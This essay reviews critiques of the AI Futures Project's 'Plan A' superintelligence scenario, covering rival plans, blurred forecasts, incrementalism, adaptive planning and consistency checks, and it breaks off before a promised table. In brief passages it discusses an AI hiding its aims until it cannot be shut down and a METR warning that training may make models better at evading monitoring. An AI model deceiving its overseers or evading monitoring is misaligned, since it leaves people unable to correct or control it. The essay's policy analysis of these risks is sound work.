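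Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defends d/acc in a similar way. In comments reproduced by Mowshowitz, he says he doesn't know whether superintelligence is close, and favours measures such as secure hardware and pandemic resistance because they are worth having in either case. Mowshowitz agrees that they are good but thinks they won't be enough if superintelligence arrives. Both could be right, since an advocate of better hardware doesn't need to write a scenario in which it saves the world unless they also claim that nothing more is needed.

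### Asking critics for a plan of their own

On its front page, the AI Futures Project asks critics to judge Plan A against the best existing plan, not against a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody faces hard choices. Larsen adds that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, so the rivals are more likely to contain hidden contradictions. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who expect to muddle through should describe that too, and suggested that muddling through might look like AI 2027.

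This demand is fair to a critic who prefers another course. Someone who thinks the deal with China has too many drawbacks, and would rather America slow down alone or keep racing, is recommending a course that has drawbacks too. A critic who wants AI safety with free markets, full privacy and no new government powers may be right that this is possible, but they should also at least outline how it would work with AI as capable as the authors expect.

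Asking critics for a rival plan is unfair to those who reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon. If it is decades away, there is no emergency for a rival plan to address. Mowshowitz accepts this, though he tells other critics to "get cracking" on an alternative. He thinks people who reject the premise are wrong, but says they should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

A critic who has found a fault doesn't need a rival plan either. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that calls Plan A the best blueprint anyone has published, argues that the plan's weakest link is conduct, not technology. That claim, if true, is useful even without a better blueprint. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that the chips the world builds up under Plan A would be "dry tinder" for a new race. Larsen responded by suggesting a variant that limits chips more and algorithms less.

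A critic can even reject Plan A outright without offering a rival plan, by arguing that it would leave the world worse off than the authors' own baseline. Patients sometimes refuse an operation because it is more dangerous than the disease, even when they know of no cure. Larsen's point about hidden contradictions shows that people know less about the rival plans, not that those plans are worse. Some of them might look better than Plan A after a year's work.

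Asking for the same level of detail would also exclude nearly everyone, because few critics can spare a team for a year. The group has tried to make such work more feasible by funding it. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to AI 2027, and Larsen says the group may offer larger ones for work that follows up on Plan A. He particularly wants full scenarios for an indefinite halt, regulation that starts domestically, an arms-control treaty on chips, and a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

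A much shorter proposal can still be specific enough to test. Buterin suggests that both camps agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and that the sceptics become more open to a slowdown if enough of these events happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory, but asks who would make such an agreement and why anybody would honour it, given how many supposed red lines people have already crossed with almost no hesitation.

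## The view that the format hides which parts are hopes

Some critics object to Plan A's form more than to the plan. A policy paper usually separates what its authors want from what they expect, if only with different headings. In a story, each event follows from the one before, and a reader may not be able to tell whether the authors included an event because they want it or because they think nothing better is achievable.

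### An optimistic forecast

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes this criticism in "Selective Optimism", an essay he published alongside Plan A in July 2026. He had spent a year as a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project, mostly criticising drafts, and the group paid him to write up the objections it hadn't resolved. He warns readers not to treat the essay as fully unbiased, but says nobody at the group reviewed it.

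Ngo calls Plan A an optimistic forecast, something between a forecast and a set of recommendations. He thinks the form is useful for showing how the details of a good future could fit together. But readers can't easily tell which details the authors want, which they are neutral about, and which they dislike but included for realism.

His main example is the handover of power to AIs in 2040. It could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or a good outcome they chose because people would be easy to persuade. Someone who dislikes the date would need a different argument in each case. If 2040 is the authors' ideal, the argument is about values and the dangers of waiting. If it is a concession, a critic would need evidence that governments could hold out longer.

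Ngo wants a far slower handover than the one in the story, which goes from "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" in 2038 to the transfer of power in 2040. He thinks most people could not understand and consent to such a change that quickly, even if experts were confident by then. He suspects that the authors might agree with him and say that nothing more gradual or democratic is feasible. But they left out both what they find implausible and what they find undesirable, so a reader can't tell why a slower handover is missing.

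The pace of progress raises the same problem. The scenario describes its slowdown as "five centuries in five years". Ngo doubts that anybody wants that, even most people who favour faster AI development. The authors may have meant the phrase as reassurance that a slowdown would not feel slow, or as a plain forecast. Ngo also worries that recommending such speed makes anything slower look politically impossible.

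Mowshowitz reports that many readers had this difficulty, and he says the authors would prefer a slower handover too. That answers Ngo's question about the date, but it also supports Ngo's complaint, because he had worked on the drafts for months and still found the text unclear.

Ngo had advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, because the pace after that depends on things like the progress of alignment research and how citizens vote. He feared that many people would hear only that the group recommends giving AIs power by 2040. Mowshowitz replies that a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have ridiculed a version without them. He is probably right that the story needs dates, but the title could have left out the year.

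### The Consortium's good decisions

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn had similar trouble with the Consortium, the group of countries that joins the deal. In the story, its members pause AI development in time, extend inspections to robots and keep publicly released AIs bad at AI research. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), 1a3orn asks whether the authors are forecasting that a body dominated by powerful countries would choose this wisely, or only hoping so. A forecast would need some reason to expect wisdom from great powers that bargain without any set procedure. If the authors are only hoping, the good results depend on something the plan doesn't provide.

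Alexander's rule is that America is wise by stipulation and everyone else behaves believably. The rule doesn't settle how to read the Consortium's good decisions, because America and China are both members. The authors can stipulate America's part in such a decision, but they still have to explain China's.

The AI Futures Project replied under the essay that it had debated how much structure to impose. It argued that open research and the threat of mutual chip destruction would improve on the status quo even if countries otherwise improvised case by case. 1a3orn was still unsure which parts were predictions. In the story, for example, many democracies influence the Consortium, and 1a3orn asked whether transparency and the threat of destruction would produce that influence or whether it was a bonus that the world probably wouldn't get. The group had argued that its plan was better than the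 alternatives, which is a different matter from how well it expects the plan to go.

As part of a case against long plans in general, Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that scenarios blur description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that the amount of detail can create "a false sense of coherence". He adds that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that quietly favours a particular outcome.

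In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project disputes the last point, saying that its writers often drafted an idea they liked, found that it conflicted with another part of the plan, and had to choose between them. This may be compatible with Krier's claim, because he is talking about stories that seem coherent to a reader, while they are talking about making a story that is coherent. A reader sees only the finished text and can't tell how many contradictions the writers removed or missed.

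### What the authors concede

The authors mostly agree with their critics that the format blurs which parts are hopes. In their response to Krier, they write that they wish they had done better, and they call the blurring "an inherent difficulty of the format". They wrote a supplement called "Plan A Assumptions" partly to clear this up, and Mowshowitz notes that Larsen points to a supplement to show which parts are aspirational and which are realistic. The authors still consider scenarios the least bad way to recommend AI policy. They think most policy papers let the writer avoid making any real claims about the future.

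A supplement helps only the people who open it, and Mowshowitz expects that most people who discuss Plan A won't read even the main text. Krier did engage with the details, including an appendix, but the authors say he still took one sentence for the wrong kind of claim. They had written that no central planner has the authority to regulate AI worldwide, and Krier read this as a complaint about the present, which would suggest that they want such a planner. They say they meant it as a constraint that any plan has to work within.

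Elsewhere the plan seems to have stated proposals more firmly than its authors held them. Krier called its "heavy tax on AI persuasion" absurd, and they replied that they don't love it either. Larsen's list of further work includes the underlying problem that nobody has a good rule for distinguishing an AI that teaches people things from one that talks them into things.

Larsen says in the comments under the response to Krier that Plan A could survive without total research transparency, and that looser transparency rules would also be compatible with it. A reader would naturally assume that total transparency is essential, because it is one of the Consortium's four principles. The group told 1a3orn that the plan would also work acceptably without its ban on open-weight models, and with much more AI use that leaves no stored record. These are large concessions, and someone who rejected Plan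 A because of the ban on open models was rejecting a part the group would give up.

The response to Krier also mixed up different kinds of claims. It lists a series of his statements as "false representations", but a commenter pointed out that several looked like ordinary disagreements. For instance, Krier thinks compulsory transparency would settle too much in advance, while the authors think it would leave more room to experiment. Even if Krier is wrong about that, he has not necessarily misrepresented anything.

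### Sorting four passages

Readers can check how serious the blurring is by asking whether each part of the story contains a goal, a baseline, a recommended action, a conditional forecast or a stipulation.

The search for chips in 2029 is easy to sort. Governments make the big buyers declare their purchases, which is a recommended act. Inspectors then trace all but about 1% of sales, which is a conditional forecast. If governments did this and inspectors lost track of a tenth of the chips, the authors would clearly have been wrong about how much inspectors could trace.

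The citizen's dividend is harder to classify. Paying Americans most of the permit fees is a recommendation, and the $45,000 each adult receives in 2032 is a conditional forecast from the group's economic model. But the authors say the average of $1,200 for people in other countries is a concession to politics. That figure is best read as a forecast of what American politics would allow, more than as a goal or advice, since they would presumably be pleased if a president paid more. This fits awkwardly with the stipulation that America chooses wisely, because it means the America in the story is wise but less than generous. Still, a reader can work this out because the authors disclosed the concession.

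In the third passage, companies resume training larger models in January 2030. By then the Consortium's members are confident that they can stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Larsen separates this event into two claims. The date is stipulated for convenience, since members who were not yet confident could stay paused. But the plan partly depends on the members eventually agreeing whether theft is possible. If they never agreed, the pause would have no natural end, and Plan A would begin to look like Plan S. A critic who doubted that they could ever agree would therefore have found a real weakness, unlike one who disputed the date, but critics can't tell this from the event itself.

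The fourth passage, which 1a3orn quotes at length, is an episode set in 2031 about continual learning, the ability of an AI to keep learning after its release. This ability would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety tests done before release.

| What happens in the story | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning | Stipulation of convenience: any risky discovery would do |
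| Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice | Conditional forecast: it should follow from open research |
| American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't | Probably a stipulation, to set up a dispute |
| The two presidents threaten and yell at each other, and Xi accepts a ban if America does too | Unclear: a conditional forecast, advice to Beijing or a hope |
| Countries ban whatever most of them think unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power | Unclear: a conditional forecast or a recommended rule |

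The last two rows matter most, because they determine whether the world avoids a dangerous technology. The authors call the weighted voting an "equilibrium", which suggests that they expect it to emerge from bargaining. But they also told 1a3orn that they had chosen how much structure to include and would accept a better scheme, which suggests that they are recommending it. A critic should answer a prediction by arguing that powerful countries would bargain their way to bad decisions, and a recommendation by proposing a better voting rule. 1a3orn understandably did some of each.

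These are only four passages, and someone else might sort them a little differently. The ones about machinery and money are fairly easy to sort, perhaps because the authors had to build models to get the numbers. The hardest to sort are those where governments make choices together, which are also the passages where a reader most needs to know whether the authors expect the outcome.

The authors may also concede too much by calling the difficulty inherent. Mowshowitz is right that a story has to follow one path out of many, but its writers can briefly explain their choice at each important turn, as they did for the $1,200. They could label just the dozen or so decisions on which the ending depends, since labelling every sentence would make a 90-page text tedious. Readers would then see the labels without opening a supplement.

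### Does detail make people believe a story?

Krier's worry about false coherence is partly a claim about psychology, and psychologists have tested similar claims. The best-known experiments are in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982 to estimate the probability of events in 1983. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations.

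The invasion and the suspension together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because every future with both is a future with the suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. A question about American oil consumption gave a smaller difference in the same direction. The analysts put a 30% fall in consumption at 0.22%, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

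Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy, and the people who made it were professional forecasters. Adding the invasion makes the story less likely but easier to believe, because it gives a reason for the break in relations. Most scenarios work by giving reasons like this, so the result is uncomfortable for anyone who writes them.

The story didn't necessarily mislead them. Each analyst saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the analysts with the shorter question guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland, while the others had a useful reminder. Similarly, a person asked without any preparation whether China would sign an AI treaty may answer "never", but may give it some chance after reading that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The higher number alone doesn't show whether a vivid story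 or a good argument changed the person's answer.

The effect also depends on the material. In the most famous version, 85% of students thought Linda, a politically outspoken graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated a later form of the experiment with 1,032 people and found the effect again for Linda, but not for James, the other character.

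Other experiments asked people to imagine an event. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll (1978) had people imagine the result. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team. In a 1982 essay, Kahneman and Tversky used the term "simulation heuristic" for the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily one can imagine it happening.

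Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) measured what people did. They visited homes in Tempe, Arizona, where a company was about to offer cable television. Some residents heard a description of its benefits, while others heard much the same points but were asked to imagine themselves enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second. This study is closer to Plan A than the Poland question is, because the aim was to get people to choose something. It is also more worrying, because the residents who imagined having cable had no better reasons to buy it than the others did. The technique would presumably have sold a bad product too.

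Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Students who imagined catching it thought it more of a threat if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles. If the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made students think they were less likely to catch it.

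Plan A seems to have affected some readers in this second way. Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who found the technology roughly plausible but couldn't picture Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction was that too many unlikely things had to go right, which is the opposite of the conjunction fallacy. He then decided the problem was simply very hard and that this was the best plan available. These are reactions people chose to post, so they don't show how common either response was.

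It is less clear whether a disclaimer protects readers. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave students a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed the students were, the more their beliefs about violence and psychiatric patients agreed with the story. It made little difference whether the experimenters presented it as fact or as fiction. This suggests that a front page saying "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" may not protect readers much. But Plan A gives odds, whereas calling a story fiction tells readers nothing about how likely its events are.

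Readers can check their own expectations against those odds. The authors put the chance that Plan A happens at 3–15%, and think a deal would have about an even chance of lasting until 2040 in good condition. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1.5–7.5% for the broad outline of the story, before counting any of its details. A reader who finishes it believing that events will probably go this way has almost certainly been swayed by the storytelling, but one who finishes it wanting governments to try has not necessarily made a mistake.

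The published odds help less with the conditional forecasts, such as whether Xi would agree to a ban after a shouting match, so the reader has to rely mostly on the story. The group's remedy for becoming attached to one future is to write many scenarios, but this may not be enough. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through several possible futures for Canada. Many raised their estimates for so many of the futures that the probabilities added up to more than 100%.

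None of these experiments used a text of Plan A's length that openly recommends a course of action and gives odds against it. Such an experiment could be run fairly cheaply. Half the participants would read the 2029 chapter, and half would read a plain list of the same proposals and the same arguments for why China might accept. Both groups would then estimate how likely China is to sign if America makes the offer. Because the arguments would be the same, a higher estimate from the chapter's readers would be the effect of the storytelling.

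## The view that societies should adjust as they go rather than follow a long plan

Rewriting Plan A as a plain list of proposals would mostly resolve Krier's complaint that stories blur hopes and forecasts. He would still oppose it, because he also objects to any big advance plan for something as large as AI and the economy. The classic arguments against such plans come from Charles Lindblom and Karl Popper, who wrote in the 1940s and 1950s about plans to run an economy or remake a society.

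### Lindblom's administrator

In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official in charge of inflation policy. The official could list everything that matters, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings and avoiding a stock market crash, then rank these values, work out how every possible policy would affect each of them, and choose the best policy. Lindblom calls this the root method because it starts from the fundamentals every time. He prefers the branch method, in which officials compare the present policy with a few slightly different ones, pick one, and expect to do the same again before long.

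His argument has roughly five steps:

1. People disagree about values, and even one person can't rank them in the abstract. How much extra unemployment is worth accepting to cut inflation depends on how much there already is of each.
2. Officials therefore find out what they want while they compare actual policies. They can't settle the goals first and look for the means afterwards.
3. Nobody has the information or the brainpower to trace all the effects of every policy, and social science can't predict the effects of a large change.
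4. If a new policy differs only slightly from the old one, officials need to predict only the difference, and they have usually seen similar changes before.
5. If they turn out to be wrong, the damage is limited and they can correct it in the next round.

People can also support the same policy without agreeing on why it is good. In Lindblom's example, liberals in Congress wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives wanted to extend it to reduce union demands for private pensions. A long plan makes such agreements harder, because each side can see where the other hopes to end up.

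Lindblom admitted that officials who work this way may miss an excellent policy that no series of small changes would lead to. In a 1979 follow-up, he added that many small steps in quick succession can change a country faster than an occasional big reform. In *Incrementalism* (2015), Jonathan Bendor judged that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning had held up well.

### Popper on blueprints

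The philosopher Karl Popper contrasted "piecemeal" with "utopian" social engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). The utopian engineer reasons that nobody can act rationally without an aim, so a government should decide what the ideal society looks like before it changes anything. Popper found this reasoning attractive and dangerous.

No experiment can show which ideal society is best, so people with rival blueprints may resort to force, the danger that concerned Popper in *Utopia and Violence*. The winners then need decades to build their society, and must keep the same aim even if people's ideas of a good life change in the meantime. Large reforms also hurt many people, who complain. A government committed to the blueprint has to ignore most complaints, including those about real mistakes. Even an honest government can't easily tell which change did the harm when it has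 made so many at once.

The piecemeal engineer reforms one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and tackles the worst existing evils rather than pursuing the greatest possible good. If a reform fails, the cause is fairly clear and it may still be possible to restore the old arrangement. Popper wanted citizens and institutions to have the critical spirit of natural science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, and small reforms are the closest thing politics has to experiments.

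Plan A partly fits both categories. Its first aim is to avert a catastrophe, and Popper thought governments should concentrate on averting evils. But within a few years it would change chip sales, research, taxes, employment and the military balance. If something went badly wrong in 2033, officials would struggle to tell which of these changes had caused it.

### Krier's case against Plan A

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier at length making a similar argument about AI. He writes that government strategies usually leave "plenty of optionality", whereas Plan A is close to a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles. He would accept such a guide for a very narrow question, but he thinks that one for the whole economy ends up resembling the worst kinds of central planning.

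He also objects that scenarios of this kind stack disputed assumptions "like a highly leveraged bet" and then recommend disruptive measures based on them. An investor who borrows heavily can lose everything after a small fall in prices. Plan A assumes, among other things, that AI will spread through the economy very quickly, that robots will soon be reliable substitutes for almost all labour, and that growth could reach 50% in 2032. If these assumptions are wrong, governments will have restricted chips and forced companies to publish their research for little benefit.

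The advice depends on fewer of these assumptions than Krier suggests, though as much is at stake as he says. Mowshowitz finds the growth forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would hold up even if growth were much slower. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, says that even a partial or badly executed version would help, as long as it kept verification and strong transparency. If so, Krier could be right about the economy in 2032 and most of the advice would still stand. The advice depends more on when superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz expects it soon, but says that carrying out Plan A would be a very large mistake if it were not coming before 2050.

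Krier also argues that people come to understand a technology by developing it, and that a pause at GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have left the world far worse off. Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks what anyone could have worked out about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if AI development had paused in 2023. Krier adds that several of the plan's mechanisms are already being developed without a master plan. These include outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe).

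Advice can also go out of date. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney expects new AI capabilities to make some assumptions obsolete and to disrupt political coalitions. He describes a case where expert opinion reversed after people realised that certain data could teach models to evade the safeguards it described. If such reversals are common, a rule that looks wise in 2026 could be harmful by 2030, so it would be better not to build a treaty around it.

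Krier makes one exception to muddling through, accepting precautionary measures for a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity risks, presumably because nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

### Normandy and the extra ten years

The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A "will obviously never happen exactly as we laid out", and that the same was true of the plans for the Normandy invasion. Allied commanders hoped to take the city of Caen on the first day but needed more than a month. At Utah Beach, American troops came ashore more than a mile from the intended spot and fought from there. The group argues that the invasion would have been hopeless without a plan.

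This fairly answers anyone who thinks a plan is useless once events depart from it, but Krier's objection is slightly different. Eisenhower commanded one force with one aim, which is much closer to the narrow question for which Krier would accept a detailed plan. Nobody commands America, China and the AI companies together, and their aims differ.

The group's better reply is that Plan A creates more room for trial and error. The group says that under the other plans, people would have a few months at most to try out ways of aligning AI and make mistakes. During the ten years that Plan A adds, private companies would try different approaches while regulators banned only the most obviously dangerous research. Companies would have to publish their research, so academics and the public could learn from the results too. The group agrees that stopping as early as GPT-2 would have been a mistake,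 and says this is why Plan A keeps scaling AI up to roughly the most capable level people can control.

Commenters on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* were not fully convinced. One wrote that it would be absurd to say, as a general view of technology, that preventing progress favours trial and error, but granted that AI may already be moving too fast for policymakers. Another pointed out that compulsory transparency is a very big change to make at the start, whatever people learn from it later.

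Both commenters have a point, but the group's reply can still be largely right. A speed limit restricts drivers but also gives them more time to react. Plan A would settle a few large matters early, such as inspections and a ceiling on AI capability, so that people could experiment with the rest. Lindblom would probably have asked whether governments could reach the same result in smaller steps. The group's August proposals for domestic regulation, which came after the exchange with Krier, partly take that approach.

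### Which mistakes can people see and undo?

Yehezkel Dror (1964), in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?*, accepted much of Lindblom's account but argued that the method works only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same from one round to the next. Adjusting as you go requires people to notice a mistake while they can still undo it. The official in charge of inflation is in a good position to do so, because price figures come out every month and the central bank can reverse a rise in interest rates if it does too much damage.

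Krier and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether advanced AI will let societies adjust as they go. Krier doubts that superintelligence will be a single entity with drives of its own, or that it will arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap. If he is right, mistakes with AI will look much like mistakes with other technologies. A product fails, customers complain, and companies and regulators respond. Plan A argues that an AI could hide its aims until people could no longer shut it down. The first clear sign of the mistake would then come too late to correct it.

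The authors say they don't expect a sudden leap either. They expect fast but smooth progress over months or years, so part of the dispute is about speed. A company can correct a model many times in a year, while a legislature may not pass even one law in that time.

It is also unclear how visible the mistakes would be. One of the commenters quotes a report on GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR warned that further training might only make models better at evading monitoring, and that testing before release can't rule this out unless the testers have deep access to the company's internal systems. This is a good argument for giving outsiders that access, but it doesn't by itself justify a capability ceiling or a treaty. People who favour trial and error should want the access too, because their approach relies on people noticing errors.

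Krier worries about a different irreversible mistake. He argues that state machinery made the horrors of the past possible more often than commerce did, and that Plan A's inspectors would look for countries that defect from the plan, not governments that abuse it. A government that has acquired the means to monitor every large data centre may not give them up. The AI Futures Project answers that an American president can already take control of an AI company or block its exports, and that publishing research would let the public see what the government sees. But Larsen concedes that Plan A gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, which he calls a genuine downside for anyone who expects them to handle that role badly.

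Each side therefore wants to preserve an option that the other's approach would put at risk. People who think a lasting loss of control to AI is much more likely than a lasting abuse of state power have a reason to accept some early commitments, while those who think the opposite have a reason to refuse them. The general case for flexibility doesn't settle this disagreement, because racing ahead can also remove options. If Krier came to think that superintelligence resembled a pathogen in this respect, his exception for biosecurity would apply to superintelligence too.

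### Planning when to change course

Flood planners face a milder version of this problem. They can't predict how fast the sea will rise, but barriers take decades to build. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) proposed a method that fixes the goal but leaves much of the route open. For each possible measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop being good enough. They then draw something like a metro map, showing which other measures would still be available at that point. They choose first steps that don't close off good routes, and they name signposts to watch so they can see when a switch is coming.

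Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the barrier lasts a hundred years, and at 10 millimetres a year it lasts fifty. The city doesn't need to know today how fast the sea will rise. But if a replacement takes twenty years to build, work has to start after a rise of 40 centimetres in the slow case and 30 in the fast one. When to act depends on how long the response takes as well as on how bad the problem has become.

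The Dutch government has planned in roughly this way since it set up its Delta Programme in 2010. The programme aims to make the country able to cope with floods, drought and extreme weather by 2050, and officials review its main decisions every six years. One of these decisions concerns the IJsselmeer, a large lake that drains into the sea by gravity. Draining it becomes harder as the sea rises, and in 2008 a government commission recommended raising the lake by up to 1.5 metres. The Delta Programme chose instead to keep the average winter level steady until 2050 with the help of pumps, and left open a smaller rise after that. If the sea rises slowly, the country will have avoided rebuilding much of the lake's shoreline unnecessarily.

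The Dutch set up a commissioner, a law and a dedicated fund in advance, so their approach differs from ordinary muddling through. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend something similar for AI, which is that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to act later. Krier prefers to keep options open, which arguably commits him to much of the same spending on capacity, because a government gains little from the option to inspect data centres if it has no inspectors.

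Governments have much less time to adjust to AI than the Dutch have to adjust to the sea. If the monitoring technology takes a year or two to develop, as Alexander expects, and superintelligence follows automated coding as quickly as in the group's story of an unrestrained race, a government that waited for automated coding before preparing would probably be too late. It would need an earlier trigger, or it would need to develop the monitoring equipment now and decide later whether to use it. Companies, unlike the sea, can also respond to a government's plans. A company that knew a certain test score would bring restrictions might try to stay just below it.

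### Buterin's triggers

Buterin's list of alarming events is meant to give people who disagree about almost everything else a set of such triggers they can agree on in advance. Sceptics would accept the list because they don't expect super-pandemics or unemployment above 25%, and the worried would accept it because they do. Similarly, in Lindblom's example, liberals and conservatives agreed on old-age insurance for different reasons. If enough of the events happened within an agreed period, a slowdown would have more legitimacy; otherwise, the worried would have to moderate their position somewhat.

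But the events that would persuade sceptics may come too late. Unemployment could still be well below 25% when AI automates its own research, because companies take time to replace their staff. Even in Plan A, where AI has time to spread, AIs and robots do only about 20% of all work in 2032. An earlier sign, such as AI doing most of the research at a leading company, would leave more time to respond, but sceptics could dismiss it more easily.

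Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep the agreement. The camps Buterin describes are loose groups of people who argue online, and nobody can sign an agreement on their behalf. Buterin suggests that a social media platform such as Twitter could help large numbers of people find and make such deals, but he says the idea is probably naive.

Governments can at least write triggers into law, though the results have been mixed. American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate passes a set level, without debating it each time. The European Union agreed to limit budget deficits to 3% of national output, but when France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers voted in 2003 not to move closer to penalties. A trigger for slowing AI would be more like the European rule, because it would require the most powerful countries and companies to give something up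 when it was worth the most to them.

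## What internal consistency shows and how to check it

Before anyone decides whether to follow a plan, critics can check whether its parts fit together. They can do this without settling whether superintelligence is near or whether Beijing would sign a treaty. "Internally consistent" can mean that a scenario contains no contradictions, that its numbers add up, or that its causes are strong enough to produce their effects, and a scenario can pass one of these tests and fail another.

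### Contradictions, sums and causes

A contradiction is the easiest fault to describe, but some apparent contradictions aren't real. Plan A requires companies to publish their research and to guard their data centres against hackers. These policies are compatible because companies publish their algorithms but keep their models' weights secret, though a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought the policies were close to opposites.

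A scenario's numbers can fail to add up even if its story has no contradictions. Plan A puts American data centres in Mongolia. A reader, citing a chatbot, objected that Mongolia's whole grid supplies about 2 gigawatts, while training Anthropic's Mythos model took about 1. The group replied that AI in the story is big enough to need new power stations anyway, so companies might as well build them in Mongolia. This answers the objection only if companies can build the power stations there fast enough.

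A more important calculation is how long a cheater would need to build superintelligence. In the group's story of an unrestrained race, superintelligence arrives about a year after the date when Plan A's rules take effect. In a branch of Plan A where China cheats, its secret project doesn't get there until about 2044. A reader asked why one year's work would take more than ten years. The group answered that the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), while the world has about 200 million.

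A rough calculation supports this answer. In his *Plan A* follow-up post, Larsen estimates that with a tenth of the compute, reaching superintelligence takes six times as long. The group thinks a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute a leading company had before the deal. If the slowdown compounds, the project would take about 14 times as long, so a year's work begun in 2030 would finish in 2044.

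The close match is probably partly luck, and the estimate is very uncertain. Larsen's 80% interval for the slowdown runs from 3.5 to 8, which means the cheat would need between about 6 and 22 years. Kokotajlo's guess that ten times the compute makes research three times as fast implies about five years. He and Larsen may be measuring different things, but the difference matters because a cheat who needed only five years would reach superintelligence in 2035, just as everyone else was stopping at the level of top human experts.

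The hardest test is whether the causes are strong enough. One way to apply it is the group's question about equilibrium, which is whether people in the story have good enough reasons for what they do. One reader argued that Plan A explains why a deal would suit China but not why it would suit Xi Jinping and the officials around him, who might lose power as ordinary citizens grew rich. Another reader replied that those officials would be in greater danger of losing power, or of being killed, if China lost the race. Both pressures could exist at once without contradiction, and the readers disagree about which is stronger.

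### Why a consistent story may still be unlikely

A story that passes all three tests could happen, but it may still be very unlikely, because many incompatible stories can pass the same tests. AI 2027's two endings may both be consistent, but at most one can happen. Similarly, the Government Office for Science describes its five AI worlds as "internally coherent, contrasting futures".

It is still useful to know that a plan is possible, because even willing governments can't carry out an impossible one. But a consistent plan may depend on several pieces of good luck.

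Adding detail to a story makes it easier to check but less probable, even if it feels more likely (the conjunction fallacy). America is less likely to build its data centres in Mongolia than to build them somewhere China could seize, because Mongolia is only one such place. But naming Mongolia lets a critic look up its electricity supply. A vague plan is more likely to come true partly because it specifies less, which also makes its mistakes harder to find.

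A wrong detail matters more when more of the plan depends on it. If Mongolia couldn't supply the power, America could build somewhere else within China's reach, but the deal would probably collapse if inspectors couldn't count chips.

### Cross-impact balances

Most readers test causes by noticing when something in a story feels wrong. This becomes unreliable when a dozen factors all affect one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, proposed a more systematic method in *Cross-impact balances* (2006). It has five steps:

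1. List the factors that matter, and a few possible states for each.
2. Score how strongly each state directly promotes or hinders every state of every other factor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
3. Choose one state for each factor. Then, for every factor, add up the scores that each of its possible states receives from the states chosen for the other factors.
4. Reject the combination if any factor has a state with a higher total than the chosen one. Ties are acceptable.
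5. Repeat this for every possible combination.

In a combination that survives, the other factors don't push any factor towards a different state.

Here is a small example with three factors: whether verification technology is ready, whether America and China have a deal, and whether AI progress is slow or fast. All the scores are invented. To keep the table short, it lists scores for only one state of each factor, and the opposite state has the same score with the sign reversed.

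| If this is true | Points for "verification ready" | Points for "deal" | Points for "slow progress" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification ready | – | +2 | 0 |
| Verification not ready | – | −2 | 0 |
| Deal | +1 | – | +3 |
| No deal | −1 | – | −2 |
| Slow progress | +1 | −1 | – |
| Fast progress | −1 | +1 | – |

The scores are simple guesses. Fast progress makes a deal a little more likely because it frightens governments, but it also leaves engineers less time to prepare the technology. A deal slows progress a lot and encourages governments to pay for verification.

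Three factors with two states each make eight combinations. Below, a positive total favours "ready", "deal" or "slow", and a negative total favours the opposite.

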